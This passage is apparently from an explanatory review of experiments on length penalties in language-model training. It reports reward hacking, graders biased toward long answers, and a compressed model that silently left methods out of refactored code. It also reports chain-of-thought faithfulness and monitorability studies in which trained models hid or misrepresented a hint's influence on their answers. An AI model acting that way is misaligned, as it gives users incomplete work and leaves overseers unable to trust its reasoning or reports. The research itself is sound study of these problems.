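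The prompt had asked for reasoning, so dropping it went against the task goal. The rate of factual errors, a common measure of quality, fell largely because shorter explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Liu, Lu and colleagues found no improvement in how well the models grounded their decisions in the policy and the content.

They call the collapse reward hacking, since the model took a shortcut to the label. But a reward that ignores the explanation gives a short explanation no advantage over a long one with the same label, so something else must have favoured the short attempts. Longer reasoning may have led the model away from labels it would otherwise have got right. The loss function may also be responsible. They used sequence-level normalisation from GSPO, hoping to reduce length bias, and one of their models was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose outputs collapsed under GSPO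 in the experiment by Liu, Yin and colleagues. No run kept the label reward and changed only the loss, so the cause is still unknown.

The fix was a reward with four equally weighted parts: the correct label, the required format, a length within a target range, and a score for the reasoning. Another model or human annotators scored the reasoning against a rubric, with criteria such as whether the reasoning correctly compared two profile pictures. The table gives the results on one moderation task as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of violations the model caught with the share of cases it flagged that were violations.

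| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Label, format, length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Asking for longer reasoning helped only one of the two models, while grading the reasoning helped both. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of these gains is uncertain. The comparison also covers only the quality of the labels, not the length of the explanations after the fix, so it can't show how far each part of the reward reversed the collapse.

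### Graders that favour long answers

For open-ended requests, developers often use a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Training a language model to score higher on the reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has tended to make answers longer.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this with Llama models of 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, a collection of long answers to general questions, training increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked at nothing but length:

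reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Simulated human judges preferred the length-only model's WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from ordinary RLHF. The judges may have favored longer answers themselves, but the length-only model's answers averaged just 118 tokens.

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. In WebGPT, the longer answer in a pair won 55.7% of the time, but the correlation between the reward model's scores and length was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most examples and made their most confident predictions where length helped predict the preferred answer.

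Their best control run used technical questions from Stack Exchange. They balanced the preference data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones, then repeated the training. Answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, shorter than before RLHF, and the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF answers 57% of the time. The bias in the data was clearly a cause of the extra length here. But on a set of dialogues, balancing reduced the correlation between score and length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

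The problem persists in newer models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) still found substantial length bias when training Qwen3 models against a more recent reward model. *MiniMax-M1* reports that language models used as graders scored longer outputs higher, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. MiniMax first varied the graders' training data, added examples designed to expose the bias, and refined the graders' architecture. These measures often failed once reinforcement learning began. The company then monitored the model throughout training for outputs that grew longer without any gain in task success, and recalibrated the grader whenever it detected them. The paper describes this process as iterative, but doesn't report how often the grader was recalibrated or include a control run.

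Reasoning may lengthen during training even if the grader never sees it. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA reports that responses lengthened rapidly during RLHF, mostly in the chain of thought, although the grader judged only the final answer. NVIDIA distinguishes this from reward hacking. Longer reasoning may have produced higher-scoring answers, or the loss function may have favoured length, but the report does not separate these explanations.

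NVIDIA responded by adding a bonus for high-quality answers that were shorter than others in their group. The company reasoned that RLHF prompts, unlike maths and coding tasks, usually don't need extensive thinking.

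## Training experiments: accuracy lost and work skipped

*Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a length penalty damaging a model. The researchers took Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta that they had already taught to solve grade-school maths problems step by step, and trained it further with GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 for every token in either case. After 50 training steps, the average response on GSM8K had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy also fell on three other sets of maths problems. On MultiArith, which resembled the model's earlier training data, it fell from 97.8% to 83.9%.

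By the standard of its reward, the model was improving. The GSM8K figures imply these average rewards:

before: 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 ≈ 0.147

after 30 steps: 0.416 − 0.005 × 48.2 ≈ 0.175

after 50 steps: 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 ≈ 0.209

Using fewer tokens raised the reward by 0.245, while the lower accuracy reduced it by only 0.183. Xie and colleagues also trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning. It got 21% right, so its reward would have been about 0.21, minus a little for the tokens in the answer. A reward that is about the same for no reasoning as for brief reasoning does little to preserve any reasoning during training.

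This penalty was unusually steep, since using 200 tokens cancelled the reward for a correct answer. The model's responses averaged only 78 tokens at the start, so it had little padding to cut. Experiments on models that reason at length, often writing thousands of tokens per problem, show a more gradual change.

### From cutting redundancy to thinking too little

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, trained models on maths problems with two kinds of length penalty, one based on fixed length bounds and one on the group comparison from *Kimi k1.5*, each at three strengths. Early in training, shorter attempts at a problem were more likely to be correct than longer attempts at the same problem. This negative correlation between length and correctness moved towards zero as training continued, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a shift from removing redundant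 reasoning to thinking too little. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster, but they also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length on competition problems outside the training set.

The correlation is a rough guide to when cutting becomes harmful. Wang and colleagues say that a model thinks too little when the correlation is positive, yet accuracy in their runs was already dropping as the correlation rose towards zero. A negative correlation also doesn't prove that shortening is safe. A model that makes an early mistake may keep writing, and the long attempt then fails because of the mistake, not its length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an average over many problems can't identify which reasoning is redundant.

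*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares models trained with several kinds of length control at different strengths, and here too accuracy peaks at an intermediate length, in both maths and code. Longer reasoning made individual attempts vary more, but a model's most common answer kept getting more accurate, even where the accuracy of single attempts had levelled off or declined. So someone who takes a single answer may do best with shorter reasoning than someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one.

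### Sudden collapse

In some runs, accuracy holds up for hundreds of training steps and then drops quickly. To study this, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, on maths under 11 different rewards, with all other settings the same. Some rewards gave a brevity bonus only to correct answers. Others also applied a length term, weighted by β, to wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and the average number of tokens for three of the runs.

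| Training step | Correct answers only, run 1 | Correct answers only, run 2 | Wrong answers too, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 |
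| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 |

The first two runs used the same reward and differed only in their random starting conditions. The first never went below 2,255 tokens and kept most of its accuracy. In the second run and the run with β = 0.01, accuracy was close to its original level at about 2,800 tokens, clearly lower at about 1,600 and very poor at about 1,000. The collapse looks sudden because these two models went from about 2,800 tokens to about 1,000 within a few hundred training steps.

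All eight methods that applied a continuous length penalty to wrong answers collapsed. Among those that penalised only correct answers or used a simple threshold, one in six did. Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group is wrong, the division cancels β, just as it cancels α when every attempt is right, so a tiny penalty pushes as hard as a large one. As the attempts become more alike in length, the push stays bounded but doesn't fade, because the differences and the standard deviation shrink together. Lee and colleagues incorrectly write that it grows without limit.

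The published formula for the runs with different values of β complicates this explanation. It gives a wrong answer a reward of −β × (1 − length / limit), which penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. If the training code followed that formula, those runs collapsed even though they encouraged long wrong answers, and the bonus for short correct answers is the likelier cause. The second run in the table shows that this bonus can cause a collapse by itself. If the formula is a misprint, the original explanation may hold. A run that clearly penalised every answer for its length also collapsed, to 68.0% accuracy at 561 tokens.

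*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* attributes such collapses to answers becoming shorter than the model's capacity allows. Its results for a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model only partly support this. When the penalty coefficient rose from 8 to 10, answers on MATH-500 shortened from 1,362 tokens to 816 and accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.9%. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 91.9% to 87.6%, but answers hardly shortened, from 139 tokens to 133. Something other than length must have changed on GSM8K, perhaps the choice of method or which problems got the remaining tokens.

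### Why some runs keep their accuracy

Many models have been trained to use far fewer tokens with little or no apparent loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues designed a reward called ACOER that gives a brevity bonus only for correct answers, measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers, and cuts the bonus when accuracy drops. In *SIRI*, Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025) moved the cap on output length back and forth between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, with no length penalty in the reward, so that the model alternately had to condense its reasoning and had room to explore. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes a simpler run with a penalty on whole responses.

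| Run | Tokens before and after | Reduction | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, per-token penalty (Xie and colleagues) | 78 → 29 | 63% | 53.9% → 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Kimi-style penalty (Wang and colleagues) | 8,809 → 2,993 | 66% | 68.4% → 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Kimi-style penalty (Wang and colleagues) | 9,250 → 3,967 | 57% | 68.9% → 64.4% |
| Distilled 7B, Kimi-style penalty (Wang and colleagues) | 7,624 → 5,792 | 24% | 55.6% → 60.6% |
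| Qwen3-1.7B, ACOER (Lee and colleagues) | 5,553 → 2,134 | 62% | 88.8% → 88.4% |
| Distilled 1.5B, whole-response penalty (*Stepwise Penalization*) | 9,988 → 5,146 | 48% | 42.3% → 42.6% |
| Distilled 1.5B, alternating cap (Wen and colleagues) | 12,333 → 7,093 | 42% | 28.2% → 40.4% |

The rows use different test problems, so only the changes within each row can be compared. The percentage of tokens removed doesn't by itself determine how much accuracy a model loses. With just over 60% of tokens removed, accuracy fell by 18 points for the Llama model but hardly at all for the ACOER model.

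Some of the difference comes from how many tokens each model could do without. The ACOER model still wrote 2,134 tokens on average, far more than the Llama model wrote before its training. The distilled 7B model, which lost no accuracy under the Kimi-style penalty, also cut far fewer of its tokens than the two Qwen3 models did.

The training method affects accuracy even when the final length is nearly the same. Wang and colleagues designed an alternative that leaves the reward unchanged and gives extra weight to the shortest correct attempt in each group. On Qwen3-4B, it averaged 4,716 tokens and 71.3% accuracy. A penalty based on fixed bounds reached almost the same length, 4,712 tokens, but only 66.3% accuracy. When they removed the ordinary training signal for correctness and kept only the preference for short correct attempts, their method's accuracy fell to 68.4%. ACOER's advantage over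 a fixed bonus is consistent with this, since ACOER weakens the pressure for brevity when accuracy suffers.

Several of these successes are also judged against the original model. Reinforcement learning on maths improves a model's maths, so this comparison can hide accuracy lost to brevity. The distilled 7B model passes a stricter test, because it reached 60.6% both with and without the penalty. The result from Wen and colleagues is less clear. When they relaxed the cap at the end of the last cycle, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 43.6% and outputs grew from 7,093 tokens to 10,049. The shorter version was much better than the original model, but about three points worse than the longer version from the same run.

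Averages can hide losses too. In the run from *Stepwise Penalization*, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 83.4% to 79.5%, while gains on other tests kept the average steady. The ACOER model fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest level of MATH-500, but that drop is only about five problems. On a separate set of 1,324 hard problems, its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1%.

### Shortcuts on tasks outside maths

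A 2026 project in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, examined what work a model skips, which can't be seen from test scores alone. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 maths problems, using Arora and Zanette's discount on correct answers at α = 0.4. The penalty counted tokens in both the chain of thought and the final answer. The researchers left out the division by the standard deviation and saw no collapse, even though training cut outputs to as little as about 15% of their original length. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also held steady, but this is a rough check because each saved version of the model attempted each problem only once.

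They then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model answered correctly in 94% of attempts, by reciting the text and checking each word. After 100 steps of training with the penalty, accuracy was 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, the model considered the text one paragraph at a time and concluded that there were no errors. Each model made 100 attempts, so about eight of the trained model's 16 failures followed this pattern. The other eight are close to the original model's six, so the switch in method could account for most of the decline.

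The model committed to the paragraph method at the start of its chain of thought. The researchers infer that the penalty affected high-level decisions and that the model seemed to anticipate how many tokens each method would take. But the model could instead have learned that quick, broad openings tend to be rewarded, without estimating token counts at all. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. A prompt to think step by step brought back the word-by-word check, which shows that the penalty had changed the model's default method but had not removed its ability to use the careful one.

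The evidence for the drop in accuracy is modest. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.044

so a drop of 0.10 is about 2.3 standard errors (the researchers, too, put it at about 2.3 standard deviations). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. All the attempts used one text with one error, and the researchers chose to examine two tasks in depth instead of sampling many. They also compared the penalised model with the original one. Without a model trained on the same problems with no penalty, the comparison can't rule out that maths training in general made the model less patient with spelling.

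The second task has that control. It came from a benchmark of code refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The model received the code for a class, a group of related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that called the method, and return the complete result. The researchers compared the original model, a model trained for 100 steps with no penalty, and their most compressed model, which was trained for another 60 steps at α = 0.6. Each model made 50 attempts at each task.

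On two tasks the compressed model did much worse. It wrote the new function correctly and started copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the extracted method had been, leaving out the methods after it. None of those methods needed changes, so the researchers reordered the class so that a method needing an edit came later. Performance recovered fully, which showed that the model was evidently able to produce the longer output.

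The researchers conclude that the model completes the task "in essence" and is lazy only about copying existing code. The reordering test supports this, since the model never left out an edit that mattered. But the model did copy unchanged methods that came before the extraction point, which it would have skipped if it were leaving out all unchanged code. Its behaviour looks more like stopping after the last necessary change. A length penalty on maths problems rewards the same behaviour, because nothing after the answer is needed.

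The objection to the researchers' reading is that the user asked for complete, working code, so returning the whole file was part of the task goal. A programmer reading the answer in a chat window may be happy to paste the new function into the old code, but a program that overwrites the old file with a partial answer will delete working methods and break anything that depends on them. A model that can return the whole file but stops early is acting on a side objective, even if the omission might be sensible in another setting.

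The omission was also hard to spot in the model's reasoning. When the researchers gave the chain of thought to a language model judge, it could not tell that methods would be missing. The compressed model never mentioned deciding to leave them out, although the same project found that its penalised models more often mentioned relying on hints planted in test questions. Comparing the input and output files would have revealed the missing methods immediately.

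On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, three penalised models gave more terse refusals and fewer refusals with an explanation. Their overall refusal rates changed only slightly, and not all in the same direction. On 100 ordinary requests from real users, a judge found little difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or amount of information between Qwen3-4B trained with the penalty and Qwen3-4B trained without it. A test this small would miss a shortcut that appears in one answer out of 50.

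### Brevity learned in one place

The MATS models were trained for brevity on maths, but they also shortened their work on spelling and code. Larger comparisons confirm that shorter outputs carry over to other tasks. After maths training with the Kimi-style penalty, Qwen3-4B used 720 tokens instead of 2,312 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. On SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level disciplines, it used 1,300 instead of 6,858. Wang and colleagues' run without a penalty also shortened these answers, to 1,268 and 4,143 tokens, so the penalty accounts for only part of the change.

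The transfer did little harm to accuracy. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 71.3% on MMLU-Pro and stayed at 37.2% on SuperGPQA, though the run without a penalty reached 41.0% on SuperGPQA. The same model had lost eight points on maths. A preference can therefore spread to many tasks but conflict with only some of them.

Training for brevity on easy problems also shortens answers to hard ones. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* trained the distilled 7B model only on GSM8K. With the coefficient set at 4, its answers shrank from 4,141 tokens to 1,906 on MATH-500 and from 12,816 to 9,056 on the competition problems of AIME 2024. The model still adjusted somewhat to difficulty, keeping a separate thinking section in only 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K but in 162 of 500 on MATH-500 and all 30 on AIME. Accuracy on AIME barely changed at this setting, but it fell from 54.7% to 42.3% with the coefficient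 at 10.

A much narrower experiment suggests limits to this spread. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each description had a longer and a shorter correct wording, such as with or without an optional "that". When training included any length penalty and no term holding the model close to its starting point, the model learned in every run to choose the shorter wording almost always. It still succeeded at its task, since both wordings were correct. It also dropped "that" in constructions it had not practised. But the preference for shorter wording carried over to only one of four unrelated kinds of wording choice, which included active or passive sentences, and only when the restraining term was absent.

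Clark and colleagues found something closer to a set of related habits than a general aim of saving tokens. The maths experiments produced broader changes, but their models also had long chains of thought, and a habit of checking less or finishing sooner applies to almost any problem. Either way, a developer who tests accuracy only on the kind of task that carried the penalty can miss the damage. The MATS researchers saw no damage when they checked competition maths, and they noticed the missing methods only when they tried code.

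All these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so it is hard to predict how far the results extend to much larger commercial models. Larger models may be able to shorten their output with less loss of accuracy. Under the Kimi-style penalty, Qwen3-8B lost 4.5 points and Qwen3-4B lost 8.1, but the larger model also kept more of its tokens. A more capable model might also be better at recognising which work a grader will check, and so skip the rest more selectively. Commercial training mixes many tasks and rewards, some of which may penalise the omissions that a length penalty encourages. Clark and colleagues note that studying leading models during training would be the best way to find the cause of such habits, but they could not do this at that scale.

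## Training experiments: what shorter reasoning leaves unsaid

The MATS project's most compressed model dropped methods from its refactored code and gave no sign of it in its chain of thought. Even when the answer is right, shorter reasoning can leave out the reasons a reader would need to check the answer or to notice what influenced it.

Much of the text that a length penalty removes is unnecessary. Arora and Zanette asked a distilled DeepSeek model what 1 + 1 is. The original model wrote more than a page, covering apples, number lines, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms. After training with the penalty at α = 0.4, it identified the two numbers, added them and gave the answer, which is all a reader needs to check it.

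In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning with a length penalty should in principle teach a model to suppress whatever it doesn't need for its final answer. Suppose a doctor mentions that colleagues favour option D, and the model picks D for that reason. Writing this down uses tokens without making D more likely to be right. However, Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that admitting such an influence may take a single sentence, while explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens. The same penalty could therefore cut the explanation but leave the admission in place.

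### How researchers measure what is missing

In one common test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with an added hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge it. Researchers report the share of switched answers that come with such an acknowledgement, and the result depends heavily on what they count as one. The measure is also noisy, because a model whose answers vary between attempts will sometimes switch to D by chance.

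Guan and colleagues handle the noise by estimating how many answers the hint must have caused. In their example, a model without the hint guesses among four options and picks D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks D in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of attempts. The hint added 60 percentage points, so it caused at least

0.60 / 0.85 ≈ 71%

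of the D answers. (The true share is 94%, but nobody can work that out from the answers alone.) A monitor, usually another language model, then reads each chain of thought and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. If it flags at least 71% of the D answers, it gets a full detection score of 1. If it flags half of them, it gets 0.50 / 0.71 ≈ 0.71. False alarms lower the result:

monitorability = detection score × √(share of answers correctly left unflagged without the hint × the same share with the hint)

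When the hint is present, the second share covers only answers other than D. A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0. The measure is somewhat lenient, since a monitor can get the maximum score while missing some of the answers that the hint caused.

A different kind of test asks whether the reasoning helps someone predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use records from real datasets, such as patients described by age, blood pressure and chest pain. A predictor, again a language model, sees one patient and the tested model's diagnosis, and has to guess the diagnosis for a second patient who differs in at most two features. It guesses once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

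faithfulness = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, Mayne and colleagues found scores between 11% and 37%.

Mayne and colleagues also found explanations that misled every predictor. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The researchers prefer this kind of test because they expect planted hints to reveal less as models stop following them.

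The two approaches can give different results for the same model. A chain of thought may attribute the answer to a professor's hint and still poorly predict what the model will do with the next patient.

### Answers that are harder to predict

Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied both approaches to models trained for brevity. They took three reasoning models with public weights, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, and trained each on 2,223 competition maths problems, separately with the cut-off from ThinkPrune, the target length from L1, and the group comparison from *Kimi k1.5*. They ran the L1 models with three budgets in the prompt, so nine trained models gave 15 settings. The table shows faithfulness as Mayne and colleagues define it, treating the chain of thought as the explanation and averaging over seven datasets. Six involve predicting something about a person, such as whether an employee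 will leave, and the seventh involves choosing whom a self-driving car should spare.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| Cut-off | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group comparison | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| Target length, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Target length, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| Target length, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

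Faithfulness fell by a statistically significant amount in 11 of the 15 settings. Eight of those 11 used a target length. The cut-off did the least harm, leaving faithfulness unchanged on two models while shortening their reasoning by 42% and 29%. On Qwen3-8B, the group comparison shortened reasoning by 65%, and faithfulness rose.

The length of the chain of thought explains little of this pattern. Qwen3-8B generated only about 350 tokens per chain of thought after training with the group comparison, but its faithfulness rose. Olmo3-7B with the 3,000-token target generated nearly three times as many and had the lowest score in the table.

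Lewis-Lim and colleagues trace most of the losses to something outside the chain of thought. They put each question to each model ten times and counted how often the answer matched the model's most common one. Where faithfulness fell, this consistency fell too, by 1 to 9 percentage points. No explanation can help a predictor guess an answer that changes from one attempt to the next, so lower consistency lowers the best faithfulness score that any explanation could achieve. For Qwen3-4B under the group comparison, that ceiling dropped from 64.0% to 49.2%. The original model had reached 32.7 / 64.0 ≈ 51% of its ceiling. If the trained model had still reached 51%, its faithfulness would have fallen by

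0.51 × (64.0 − 49.2) ≈ 7.6 points

and the actual fall was about 9.5. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about 80% of the loss. By the same calculation it accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings. Across all 15, changes in faithfulness tracked changes in consistency closely (a correlation of 0.87) and changes in length only weakly (0.46). Some of the first correlation is built in, because consistency sets the ceiling on the score.

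The starkest case is a diabetes dataset. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, the model answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still gave much the same reason as before, presenting prediabetic glucose as the main risk, but its faithfulness on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

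A doctor relying on that model has lost something important, mostly because the model's decisions became erratic and less because it left out a reason. On other datasets, training had the opposite effect. Qwen3-4B trained with a target length became more consistent at predicting who would respond to a bank's marketing, and its faithfulness on that task rose by around 20 points.

It is also unclear how much of the inconsistency the length pressure caused. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had no model trained on the same maths problems without length pressure, so narrow training on maths could be part of the cause. In the maths experiments of *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, longer reasoning made individual attempts vary more, so shortness by itself is not an obvious cause.

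Two results do point to missing or misleading reasons. For Qwen3-4B with targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, inconsistency explains only about a quarter of the loss, so most of it must come from less useful reasoning. The other result is that reasoning made predictions worse for pairs of patients who got different answers, where an explanation ought to be most useful. Even the original models' reasoning lowered the predictors' accuracy on these pairs by 2 to 3 points. In one pair, the patients differed only in genetic risk. Olmo3-7B answered no for the patient at low risk and yes for the one at medium risk, but its reasoning about the first patient set aside genetic risk and relied on glucose. The three predictors that read this reasoning all guessed no for the second patient, while the three that did not read it all guessed yes. After training for brevity, reasoning on such pairs lowered accuracy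 by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### What a monitor still catches

To measure monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the models two kinds of cue. The first tested sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user wants to hear. The model had to help a user with a decision, such as whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy, and was given information about the user's leanings, either as a short profile or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. The second was a sentence added to each of 150 medical exam questions, presenting a wrong option as the view of most colleagues or as the most frequent diagnosis. The monitor read only the chain of thought.

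Sycophancy stayed visible in the reasoning. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still opened with a summary of the user and connected the answer to it, as in "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects". A likely reason is that the user's views were part of the material the model had to work with, so they were useful in its reasoning.

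Models lost the medical cues more easily. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with the 512-token target fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop depended more on compression, meaning how far a model's reasoning had shrunk from its original length (a correlation of 0.68), than on the absolute amount of text, which was again a poor guide. Olmo3-7B with this target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after training with the cut-off, yet it scored 0.49 against 0.83.

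Training hid the cue's influence in two ways. Some chains of thought no longer mentioned the cue. The monitor judged that the trained Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 40% of the answers that matched it, compared with 6% for the original model. One question described a patient with rigid muscles and a high fever after surgery. The right drug was dantrolene, but the cue named cyproheptadine. Both versions of the model chose cyproheptadine. The original gave the cue as its reason, while the trained version gave clinical reasons for the drug.

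Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached independently, and such cases rose from 11% to 37%. One chain of thought included the sentence "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". These cases are harder to defend as harmless compression, because the model still mentions the cue but misleads the reader about its role.

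The cues also influenced some of the models more after training. Before training, the colleagues' supposed opinion raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B chose the wrong option by 21 percentage points. After training with the 512-token target, the increase was 31 points, so the model was misled more often, and it also revealed the influence less often. There was no such increase for sycophancy.

These worst cases may overstate the effect of a hidden preference for brevity. The models with the largest losses were told in the prompt to think for 512 tokens, so brevity was part of their task. The group comparison is a better example of a side objective because no user asks for brevity, and it showed a much smaller effect on monitorability.

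### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Earlier experiments with planted hints reached opposite conclusions about how a length penalty affects faithfulness. According to the MATS researchers, Arora and Zanette reported that their penalty reduced faithfulness, and counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The MATS researchers tested the same trained models on about 5,000 general-knowledge questions, used a language model as judge, and found that faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty. It also rose in the Qwen3-4B and 8-billion-parameter Nemotron models they trained themselves.

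The two groups measured faithfulness differently. The MATS judge counted a chain of thought as faithful only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model writes that the professor thinks the answer is D but that it must work the problem out independently, and then chooses D. A keyword search counts this as faithful, but the MATS judge counted it as unfaithful because the model mentions the hint while denying its influence. A penalty could remove many of these passing mentions without reducing how often the model openly relies on the hint. The two measures would then move in opposite directions, though neither would be wrong.

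The rates were also quite different depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. When the MATS researchers repeated the keyword search, they had to try several placements before their results matched those of Arora and Zanette for all but one of the trained models. For their own tests, they mostly put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers.

The MATS researchers next checked whether shorter answers explained the increase in faithfulness. Researchers at Anthropic had noticed earlier that shorter chains of thought were more often faithful, so a penalty might raise faithfulness simply by making a model write more of the short answers it already wrote sometimes. The MATS researchers sorted Qwen3-4B's answers by length and found that the penalised versions were more faithful than the original even among answers of equal length. They then calculated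 how faithful the original model would have been if its answers had been as short as those of the most heavily penalised version. The shift in length could account for about 41% of the increase.

Anthropic linked shorter chains of thought to faithfulness, while Guan and colleagues found that longer ones are generally easier to monitor. These findings may not conflict, because the comparisons differ. Guan and colleagues mainly compared models set to think for more or less time, across a broad set of tests that included sabotage and impossible coding tasks. A model given more time may write down more of what a monitor needs. Anthropic compared answers from the same model to a single kind of question, where a chain of thought may instead be long because the model wavered or built an elaborate case for the hinted option. Neither finding shows how a length penalty during training would affect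 a model.

After a model switched its answer to the hinted option, the MATS researchers also showed the model its own chain of thought and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They asked again in negated form to cancel out any general leaning towards yes or no. Where the chain of thought had mentioned the hint, the penalised models reported using it more often than the original model did. The difference remained when the penalised models read chains of thought written by the original, so the shorter text was not the only reason.

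The researchers have no convincing explanation for these findings. They looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to faithfulness but could not construct a reliable one. They also counted how often the models reconsidered, using the word "wait" as a marker, and the results were mixed. One guess, from reading examples, is that a model undecided between its own answer and the hinted one sometimes settles the choice by citing the hint.

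A simpler possibility is that the penalty made the models follow hints more often, which can raise measured faithfulness without making them more candid. Chance switches count as unfaithful because the model has no influence to report. In an invented example, 50 switches happen by chance and the hint causes another 100, half of which the model credits to the hint. Measured faithfulness is 50 / 150, or 33%. If the hint then causes 200 switches and the model still credits it for half of them, the figure rises to 100 / 250, or 40%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did find that Qwen3-4B was more easily swayed by medical cues after training. Guan and colleagues' score corrects for chance switches, but the MATS measure does not.

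The degree of compression explains some of the differences within the study by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, but not why its results differ from those of the MATS project. The MATS researchers also compressed their models heavily, yet found that faithfulness rose roughly in line with compression throughout the range they tested. They did expect the trend to reverse eventually. A model that writes no chain of thought can't acknowledge a hint there. In all their models, faithfulness peaked at about the same answer length, and shorter answers were less faithful.

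The two projects' results differ less if we exclude the models trained with a budget in the prompt. One project found small losses in monitorability, and the other found gains on a stricter measure of acknowledgement. Neither found that a length penalty alone made models routinely conceal a hint.

### A penalty on words

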